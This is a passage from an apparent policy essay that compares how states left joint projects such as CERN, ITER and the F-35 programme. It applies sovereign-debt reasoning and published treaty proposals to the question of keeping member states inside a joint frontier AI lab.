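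Expelling a member that supplies parts is also awkward for the project. In 2019 the Pentagon planned to wind down Turkey's part in the F-35 programme by March 2020, according to DW's *US removes Turkey from F-35 program* (2019). It later said that Turkish contractors would keep making parts through 2022, according to Turkish Minute. The eight remaining partners signed a new memorandum without Turkey, and Washington formally notified Turkey of its removal in April 2021.

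Turkey was still outside the programme in early December 2026. President Trump said in July that he would lift the sanctions, but later that month the State Department told Congress that Turkey had "not yet met these conditions" for receiving the jets, according to The Media Line's *US Says Turkey Still Barred From F-35s*. On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the missiles and would get F-35s. No country had yet agreed to take the missiles, and Russia says any transfer needs its approval.

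American law limits what Trump can do about Turkey's exclusion from the F-35 programme. A defence act for 2020 forbids the Pentagon to transfer any F-35 to Turkey until the secretaries of state and defence certify that the missiles are gone and that Turkey has given credible assurances for the future. The sanctions law adds a 90-day wait, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Στον «σκόπελο» του Κογκρέσου η συμφωνία Τραμπ* (2026). Turkey has asked for its original order of 100 aircraft on the old terms. El Cronista's *F-35 fighter jets* (2026) predicts that Turkey will buy the jets like any other customer, which would not necessarily restore its role in making them.

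### How long the costs lasted

The table sets out the main facts of the five cases.

| State and project | Why it went | What it owed | What others did | Whether they trusted it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, CERN, end of 1968 | Cost of membership | Reduced dues until it left | Kept helping its researchers | Readmitted it in 1982, with reduced dues for six years |
| United States, ITER, 1998 | Cost and management | No construction share yet agreed | Continued and restructured the project | Accepted its return in 2003; it pays about 9% of construction |
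| France, European fighter, 1985 | Wanted a lighter aircraft and its own industry | No large development contract yet | Built the Typhoon without it | Began another joint fighter with it in 2017, which failed in 2026 |
| Australia, French submarines, 2021 | Preferred an American and British deal | €555 million | Recalled ambassadors; trade talks at risk | Restored relations by June 2022 |
| Turkey, F-35, removed in 2019 | Bought Russian missiles | Lost its place after committing $175 million | Expelled and sanctioned it | Made only a conditional offer by December 2026 |

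Spain spent almost fifteen years outside CERN, but that was largely its own choice, since the Council readmitted it four months after it applied. The United States stayed out of ITER until its government wanted to rejoin. Turkey is the only one of the five whose partners kept it out for years while it was trying to return.

Turkey's exclusion has lasted partly because Turkey still has the missiles. Congress also wrote the conditions into law, which makes it harder for a president to sell Turkey the jets. No such law binds partners who only stop trusting a state, and the partners of the other four relented as soon as cooperation was useful again.

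A state finds it easier to leave if it has a good outside option, meaning the best it can get after leaving, but a government that cares little for the project may leave even without one. France had an aircraft industry that could build a fighter without help, and Australia had another supplier. Spain had almost nothing to fall back on. Aguilar-Benitez describes a country that entered the 1960s without experimental facilities in modern physics, and it lost much of its small research community by leaving. Its government left anyway, probably because it put little value on particle physics.

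These five cases cannot show how often the fear of such costs keeps states from leaving, because the states that leave are mostly those with little to lose, as with withdrawals from international organisations. A better test would need records of governments that considered leaving and decided against it, but such discussions are mostly private.

Spain's second period at CERN hints at what such records might contain. Spain fell badly behind with its dues twice but did not leave again. By then it had research groups in many universities, and its industry had won a large role in building the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, including making a third of the casings for its main magnets. Spain had far more to lose by leaving than it had in 1968, even if leaving had not hurt its reputation.

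## Does the debt argument carry over to a joint frontier AI lab?

A state in a joint AI lab is in some ways like a borrower. It receives something valuable, and its partners rely on it to give something back for years. Bulow and Rogoff proved that a country will not repay merely to keep its access to loans if it can save safely abroad. A similar argument might show that a member will not stay in a lab merely to keep its place there.

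### What a member borrows and repays

The terms of the debt argument translate roughly as follows.

| Sovereign debt | Joint AI lab |
|---|---|
| Loan | Know-how, trained staff and access to the lab's models |
| Repayment | Later contributions, and obedience to shared limits on AI development |
| Loss of future loans | Loss of the lab's later results |
| Saving abroad | Spending the same money on a national AI programme |
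| Cash-in-advance contract | Paying another developer to use its models |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows what such terms might be. It proposes a lab led by the United States and eight allies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would invest money in return for votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips. They would also agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without its approval.

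In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a country defaults when its debt peaks, because from then on it pays its lenders more than it receives. A member of a joint lab has a similar incentive to leave when it still owes more than the value of what it can get only by staying. Suppose a member still owes $30 billion in contributions, and a national programme costing $20 billion would replace everything it would lose by leaving. Leaving would save it $10 billion. Early in the project a member would probably stay, because members pay for buildings and chips first and most of what they can learn comes later. The temptation to leave grows once the member has learned most of what it came for but still has contributions to pay.

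The comparison with debt is imperfect because a bank no longer has the money it lends, whereas a lab can still use the methods it teaches a member. When a member leaves, its partners lose its contributions and may gain a rival, but they keep the knowledge. They might therefore share know-how even with a state they expected to leave, while Bulow and Rogoff's lenders would lend nothing to a state they expected to default. A member may also have a right to leave, but a borrower has no right to default.

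### Know-how stays with the leaver

The debt argument fits a lab best where knowledge is concerned, because nobody can repossess what an engineer has learned. The nearest precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. A state that left could hardly have returned what it had learned from them.

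A lab could limit what its members take away. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that researchers work in separate compartments, sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and accept a ban on similar work elsewhere. These rules would bind individual scientists, but a government that wanted its scientists for a national programme could decline to enforce them at home.

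Forethought suggests encrypting the models, if technically feasible, and dividing them among the founding members so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A departing state would then lose the models but keep its researchers' knowledge of how to build them.

### Whether the lab has competitors

Bulow and Rogoff thought that a borrower would lose little by changing banks, but a state could lose a great deal by leaving the only lab of its kind. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would require cloud-computing companies to block large training runs for anyone else, and would restrict exports of advanced chips.

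Such a monopoly would last only as long as states enforced it, and a state that left to start its own programme would stop enforcing it at home. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that a limit based on computing power could become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade, but faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

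If there were no ban, a state that left could pay to use a commercial developer's models. These would be a decent substitute for ordinary purposes, though a government that feared being cut off might not want to depend on a foreign company.

If the members blocked a former partner from buying chips or models, that would be a direct sanction. Under Forethought's proposal, any country that trained very large models without permission would face this sanction and lose all AI-related trade. But non-members that stayed within the training limit would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits. A state that wanted only to stop paying could therefore leave, stay within the limit and lose fairly little.

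### Whether a national programme can replace the lab

A small bank deposit earns roughly the same rate of interest as a large one, but a small AI programme cannot produce a small share of a frontier model. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. A member paying 2 per cent of that would save $20 billion by leaving, far too little to train a model of similar size.

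The proof also assumes that the country is too small to affect the world interest rate. The lab's smaller members are likewise unlikely to affect the course of AI by leaving, but they are the least able to continue alone. The United States is the most able to continue alone, but it is not small. Forethought's proposal would give it 52 per cent of the votes and half of the lab's computing power. If it left, the others might have no working lab from which to exclude it.

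The debt argument depends on a defaulter being able to insure itself against the risks its lenders had covered. Members of a joint lab share in whichever line of research succeeds, whereas a state that leaves may choose the wrong one for its national programme. It cannot buy insurance that would give it a frontier model if that happens. This gives members a reason to stay, which is stronger the more uncertain the research is.

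Bulow and Rogoff assume that investors can see what the country does. But a member of a joint lab might build up its own programme in secret, preparing to leave while still receiving know-how. After it left, the others might also suspect it of ignoring safety limits, and act against it out of fear rather than to punish a broken promise.

The proof's last major assumption is that the country's future income has a finite present value, which ensures that the debt eventually peaks. A lab might never reach the corresponding danger point if its future results were always worth more than the contributions still due.

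### How fast the know-how ages

AI know-how seems to lose its value quickly, judging by how soon developers catch up with one another. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

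Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, that puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for similar skills. Finke finds a similar gap between countries, with China's models about seven months behind American ones.

At that pace, much of what a departing state took from a lab would be available to everyone within a year. A state that also had to build data centres might not be able to use its knowledge before then. The fastest planned construction time Finke cites for a very large centre is 12 months, although one frontier facility took only about four. A state that already had the computing power could start at once.

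The short gap between open and closed models also means that exclusion would do little harm to a departing state, which could download a model only a few months behind the lab's best. But estimates of this gap come from a market in which many companies compete and some give their models away. If states enforced a ban on advanced AI outside the lab, open models would probably fall much further behind, and exclusion would do more harm.

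### Whether the lab's benefits run out

The benefits of a lab whose only purpose was to build AGI would run out, like those of the single space station in Cole and Kehoe's Minneapolis Fed article. Once the system existed and every member had a copy, the members would have little left to withhold from one another.

Forethought's draft treaty would also be an interim arrangement that definitive agreements would replace within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If members expected cooperation to stop then, they would have nothing to protect in the final years, and, as with the shared oil field, cooperation could break down earlier too.

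An end date does less harm if members expect to renew the agreement. Intelsat also began with interim agreements. Definitive ones replaced them in 1973, and governments kept it going until its privatisation in 2001. The United States lost its majority under the new terms, which capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent, but it stayed, presumably because it still valued the network.

Know-how goes out of date quickly, which could help a lab's benefits last. A member that learned this year's methods and left would soon need the next year's as well. A lab that kept improving its models and protecting them from theft would be more like a space station that the partners had to supply every year.

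This would change if the lab built a system that could do AI research as well as its scientists. A member able to copy that system could make its own improvements, so it would stop needing its partners just when leaving might offer the largest gain. Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted models among the founding members is partly meant to prevent this if the United States tried to take control.

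A lab that reached this stage could keep a member only if leaving would damage another relationship the member expected to still need, such as trade or an alliance. Cole and Kehoe described this spillover.

### How large the loss elsewhere must be

An invented example shows how large that damage would have to be. A member that leaves makes a one-time gain of 10, after subtracting what it loses inside the lab. The 10 could be the $10 billion in the earlier example. Because other states then trust it less, the member loses a fixed amount every year, starting a year after it leaves.

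| Discount factor (β) | How long the loss lasts | Yearly loss needed to deter leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Permanently | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | Ten years | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | Three years | 4.10 |
| 0.9 | One year | 11.11 |
| 0.6 | Permanently | 6.67 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent loss of 1 a year has a present value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9, so the loss must be at least 10/9, or about 1.11, a year to offset a gain of 10. If the loss lasts only three years, a loss of 1 a year has a present value of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or 2.439, so the yearly loss must be at least 4.10. With a discount factor of 0.6, even a permanent loss of 1 a year has a present value of only 1.5.

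How long the loss would last is hard to predict. The worst of the quarrel over Australia's submarines lasted about nine months, while Schmidt found that states that had left treaties were still getting less cooperation from former partners ten years later. Bulow and Rogoff noted that lenders in a reputation model must coordinate, because each needs to know how long the others will wait before lending again. A lab's nine founding members could agree on how long to wait more easily than hundreds of banks could, although each would still be tempted to resume profitable business early.

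The gain of 10 also depends on whether the other members continue to respect the limits, since a state that leaves to build more powerful AI benefits most if they do. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes barriers to withdrawal partly because others might follow a state that left to race ahead. If a member expected others to follow it and its gain to fall to 5 as a result, every loss in the table would halve.

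These calculations assume that the loss is the same every year, a case Cole and Kehoe use because it gives a simple condition. When the value of a relationship changes over time, they write, one has to work out how everyone will behave over the whole relationship. With advanced AI, the most likely reason for such a change is that some states may stop needing others.

### If goodwill is about to lose its value

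A patient government can behave like an impatient one if it expects other states' goodwill to lose its value. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, but it thinks that each year there is a one in three chance that advanced AI will make that goodwill permanently worthless. This lowers its effective discount factor to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the risk of losing office lowers a leader's in the same way. The yearly loss needed to keep the government in the lab rises from 1.11 to 6.67.

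*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) gives one reason to hold such a belief. It argues that the leading AI country might eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, a country that is slightly ahead can pull further ahead.

Suppose one economy is seven months ahead of another on the same path. If both grow 3 per cent a year, the leading economy is about 1.7 per cent larger. If both double every year, it is 50 per cent larger, and if they double every month, it is 128 times as large.

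The American research institute RAND calls a lead of this kind a decisive economic advantage. It arises when better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another, and the leader keeps pulling further ahead of its followers. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about the RAND report, argues that countries that catch up in AI models may still lag in using them and building the infrastructure they need. If so, the short gap between open and closed models would not guarantee that followers stay important to the leader.

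According to *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, countries without frontier systems would have very little economic or political leverage if the most dramatic predictions about AI came true. The leading country might then have little to fear from their distrust, although the article also suggests that reality may be more complicated.

These beliefs would weaken reputation most for the member best placed to leave. A member that expected to fall behind would need its partners' goodwill more than before, but one that expected to lead would care less about being distrusted and might want to leave before the others could stop it. Its partners would also have more reason to act quickly, for example by cutting off its chips. Forethought warns that countries close to AGI may not behave as they do today, because they would fear losing all their power if another country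 got there first.

### Why goodwill might stay valuable

Trade could keep reputation valuable even for the leading state. Finke considers an agreement to limit AI under which no member could halt another's programme by force. He argues that a great power would then comply mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation would be especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI kept gaining from trade with each other, though he calls those continued gains uncertain.

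Some of that trade would probably continue. The leader would still need materials, land and equipment from abroad, including the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and German contributions to chipmaking that Forethought counts as essential. A country that bought its AI from abroad might also have to trust the seller with its hospitals, banks and armed forces, so it would have good reason to ask how that seller had treated its partners in the lab.

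Suppose the loss from being distrusted grew by 5 per cent a year as trade grew. With a discount factor of 0.9, a first-year loss of only 0.61 would be enough to deter a member from leaving for a gain of 10.

However, continued trade would not be enough to make the leader value goodwill if it became the only seller. Customers would have to buy from it even if they distrusted it, though they might demand better terms. Goodwill would still matter to the leader only if other states could buy elsewhere or withhold something it needed.

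The leading country might also never outgrow the rest of the world, since it could do so only if it tried hard, according to Forethought, which published Davidson's analysis. A government that expected to keep trading much as it does now would therefore have less reason to dismiss its partners' opinion.

A government can decide whether to stay without settling this question. In the example, if it thinks goodwill is equally likely to matter for only three more years or permanently, a yearly loss of 1.75 will deter it from leaving. If it thinks the shorter period has a nine in ten chance, the loss must be 3.23.

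## What do proposals for AI agreements rely on to keep states in?

The founders of a joint lab can write penalties for leaving into the agreement, so they need not rely on goodwill alone. In published proposals for AI agreements, these penalties range from almost nothing to air strikes.

### What states have agreed so far

Governments have mostly agreed to talk about AI and to test it together. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, which evaluate advanced models, pledged to run joint exercises and share test data. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), this was the first formal partnership of its kind, and other countries have since copied it. Safety institutes have also formed an international network. Including China could be difficult because the United States and its allies might be reluctant, according to IAPS's *Key questions for the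 International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. The United Nations has a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in January 2026 *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) was still suggesting an agenda for it.

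None of these arrangements gives states a frontier lab to run together. The Canadian-British project called the Frontier AI Research Lab is a five-year academic partnership steered by the company Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London, according to *Cambridge role in new AI research lab courtesy Canada-UK alliance* (Quested, 2025). Finke wrote in 2026 that efforts towards an international agreement to limit AI were still at a very early stage.

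### Relying on distrust

Finke's own proposal depends most on reputation. He imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. He assumes that they could not shut down one another's AI hardware, so a great power that broke the agreement would suffer only minor material losses.

A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. The members would want to be free of the cap before the outsider caught up, and the fastest construction of such a centre took about four months. With twelve months' notice, they might remain bound by the cap for eight months after the outsider was ready.

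With such a short notice period, a state that wants to exceed the cap can leave lawfully and do so in four months, so breaking the agreement gains it only a four-month head start. The fear of distrust might well outweigh that gain. But distrust would do much less to stop the state from leaving lawfully, since Schmidt found that countries outside a treaty hardly react when a member withdraws.

### Relying on force

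A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, relies on direct sanctions. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and ban large training runs as well as research that brings superintelligence closer.

The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to surrender or disable, under supervision, its advanced chipmaking equipment and every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Article XV*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, contains the same terms.

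A state that left would still face what MIRI calls protective actions. If there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a state that did this within the rules. That makes punishing less risky, although the target could still hit back.

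These terms give a state that wants superintelligence little reason to leave lawfully. It would lose its chips and then face attack if it tried to replace them. It might do better to break the treaty while it still had its chips, or to cheat in secret. MIRI proposes inspections to prevent this. Members that broke the rules would face the same protective actions as states that had left.

MIRI's proposed treaty would also reward states for staying, since only members could buy AI chips and the machines that make them. Its governing council could limit chip production so that no member built up a stockpile for use after leaving.

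### Relying on trade and technical controls

Forethought's proposal combines sanctions with controls built into the lab. It would exclude countries that break the training limit from AI-related trade, divide the encrypted models among the founding members, and spread the lab's data centres over several countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches that could shut the centres down. The switches and the divided models are mainly safeguards against an American takeover.

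Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so the Vienna Convention's default rules would decide whether a member could lawfully leave. Enforcement decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent, so the other members could not pass a decision against it while it remained a member.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lab for European countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, at a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. The members could suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it for leaking that technology or deliberately obstructing the lab. These penalties could discipline a member that wanted to stay, but expulsion would not deter one that wanted to leave. The plan's chapters on governance, membership, funding and law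 set no terms for leaving. They mention only that CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding and are then in theory free to withdraw.

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, a paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) draw on laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and consider how a joint AI lab could protect its secrets and respond to threats to global security. Such controls could reduce what a departing state took with it, and so its gain from leaving, but would not by themselves penalise it for leaving.

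The table compares the four proposals whose terms bear most directly on leaving.

| Proposal | Way out | What a departing state would face |
|---|---|---|
| Finke | Four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances | Mainly distrust |
| MIRI | Twelve months' notice in extraordinary circumstances | Loss of its chips; sabotage or attack if it pursued superintelligence |
| Forethought | No clause | Loss of access to the models; loss of AI-related trade if it broke the training limit |
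| Petropoulos and colleagues | No terms set; CERN's seven-year commitment as a precedent | Loss of access to the lab |

### Holding a leading AI power

A state whose own companies build frontier models is the hardest to keep in. It may expect to need other countries' goodwill less as AI improves, so the distrust that Finke relies on would deter it less. Excluding it from AI-related trade would also hurt the countries that did so, because they would lose access to some of the best models. Forethought proposes hiring companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to do the lab's work, so if the United States left, it could keep many of the people who knew how to build the lab's systems.

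Kill switches and divided models might stop a leading power from seizing the lab's finished system, but they would not stop its companies from training another. The switches could also fail. MIRI warns that current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass it, and half of the lab's computing power would be in the United States.

A threat to attack a nuclear power is hard to believe. MIRI's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Few governments would bomb data centres in the United States or China, even if a treaty allowed it.

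A leading power might have a better reason to stay if its departure would free its main rival from the same limits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty either. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the United States and China should back a single lab because a race between the two countries would be a mistake. If either country left, it could expect the race to resume.

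This deterrent weakens if a country believes it would win the race. MIRI suggests stronger measures for that case, but its draft leaves them out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either measure could immediately hurt even a superpower, but each country would have to trust the others not to use it in an unrelated dispute.

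### Holding a supplier of chip equipment

Countries with frontier AI models depend on essential chip equipment from countries that may have no such models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. Forethought suggests that these supplier countries could persuade the United States to share control of AI by threatening to withhold equipment or to supply China instead.

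The same dependence would protect a supplier that left the lab. If the other members cut off all AI-related trade with the Netherlands, they would lose access to new Dutch machines, so the Dutch government could reasonably doubt that they would. However, a supplier's own threat to stop sales works slowly, because a leading power could keep training models with the chips it already had. AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

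MIRI's exit terms would probably be hardest on countries that build advanced chipmaking equipment. A departing state must surrender or disable this equipment, which for these countries could mean closing a whole industry. That risk would discourage them from leaving, but also from joining.

Reputation might matter more to a supplier state than to a leading AI power. A chipmaker that builds a factory around a foreign machine needs parts and engineers for years, so it has reason to care whether the supplier's government keeps its promises. That government would worry less if China would buy what its old customers stopped ordering. Forethought expects the lab to raise total chip demand so much that the companies would lose nothing by giving up sales to excluded countries. If so, a supplier would have less reason to leave the lab for the Chinese market.

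### Holding a paying member with no frontier programme

A country that only contributes money would have good reason to believe a threat to cut off its access to AI, because the other members could carry it out without losing much. But Forethought's trade sanction would not apply to it, because it has no programme that could break the training limit. If it stopped paying and left, it would lose only what its contributions had bought.

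A country in good standing would receive a small income from the lab even if it contributed nothing, because Forethought's proposal would reserve 10 per cent of the equity for such countries. Half of this would be divided equally and half according to population. If 150 countries qualified and the lab paid out $100 billion, a country with 1 per cent of their combined population would receive about $83 million. A founding member with a 2 per cent stake would receive $2 billion, but it would also have paid 2 per cent of the costs.

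The European plan has a similar weakness. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay substantially less and get cloud-based products and less sensitive research. A full member that wanted to pay less might ask to become a partial member.

Such a country might also join a rival project. A memo published by the Paris Peace Forum urges "bridge powers" outside the United States and China to train frontier models together. It argues that they can still afford this but that "the window is closing". If that is right, paying members will find it harder to replace the lab as training becomes more expensive.

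Reputation probably constrains this kind of member most, because such a state depends on larger states for much more than AI. Its departure would also do the least damage, unless others followed.

### Whether harsh terms keep states out

A government may never join an agreement if it expects severe consequences for leaving. Finke thinks this risk is especially large for AI, because governments are likely to change their minds about its dangers and benefits faster than in other fields. He also expects that members with too little freedom under an agreement would be more likely to break it.

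Suppose a government values membership at 10 if it stays, but sees a one in five chance that it will have to leave. If leaving would cost it 5, joining is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

If leaving would cost it 60, joining is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4,

and it stays out. But harsh terms bind the other members too, and an agreement is worth more to a government that can rely on the others to stay. If the harsher terms raised the value of membership from 10 to 20, joining would be worth 4, and the government would sign.

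Harsh terms suit governments that are very afraid of what the others might do. Finke notes that states fearing nuclear war accepted unprecedented international inspections of their nuclear facilities. He assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be about as worried as governments were about nuclear war in the 1960s. MIRI acknowledges that in mid-2025 the United States and China were not concerned enough to halt AI development. It therefore suggests starting with declarations and exchanges of information, and adding binding limits later.

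MIRI doubts that penalties are always enough, since North Korea accepted sanctions to get nuclear weapons. Forethought says the specifics of its own plan are almost certainly wrong. It also thinks many of the threats other countries might make against the United States are unlikely at present.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up with the members. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But that treaty only delayed withdrawal. It was to last about 14 years, and any member could end it on two years' notice. Several members violated its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice.

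Governments would find a minimum term like this easier to accept than a permanent treaty. Finke recommends five years for his own agreement, after which the members could extend it by two years or let it end. If AI develops as quickly as he expects, even five years could cover the whole period in which a state would gain most by leaving.
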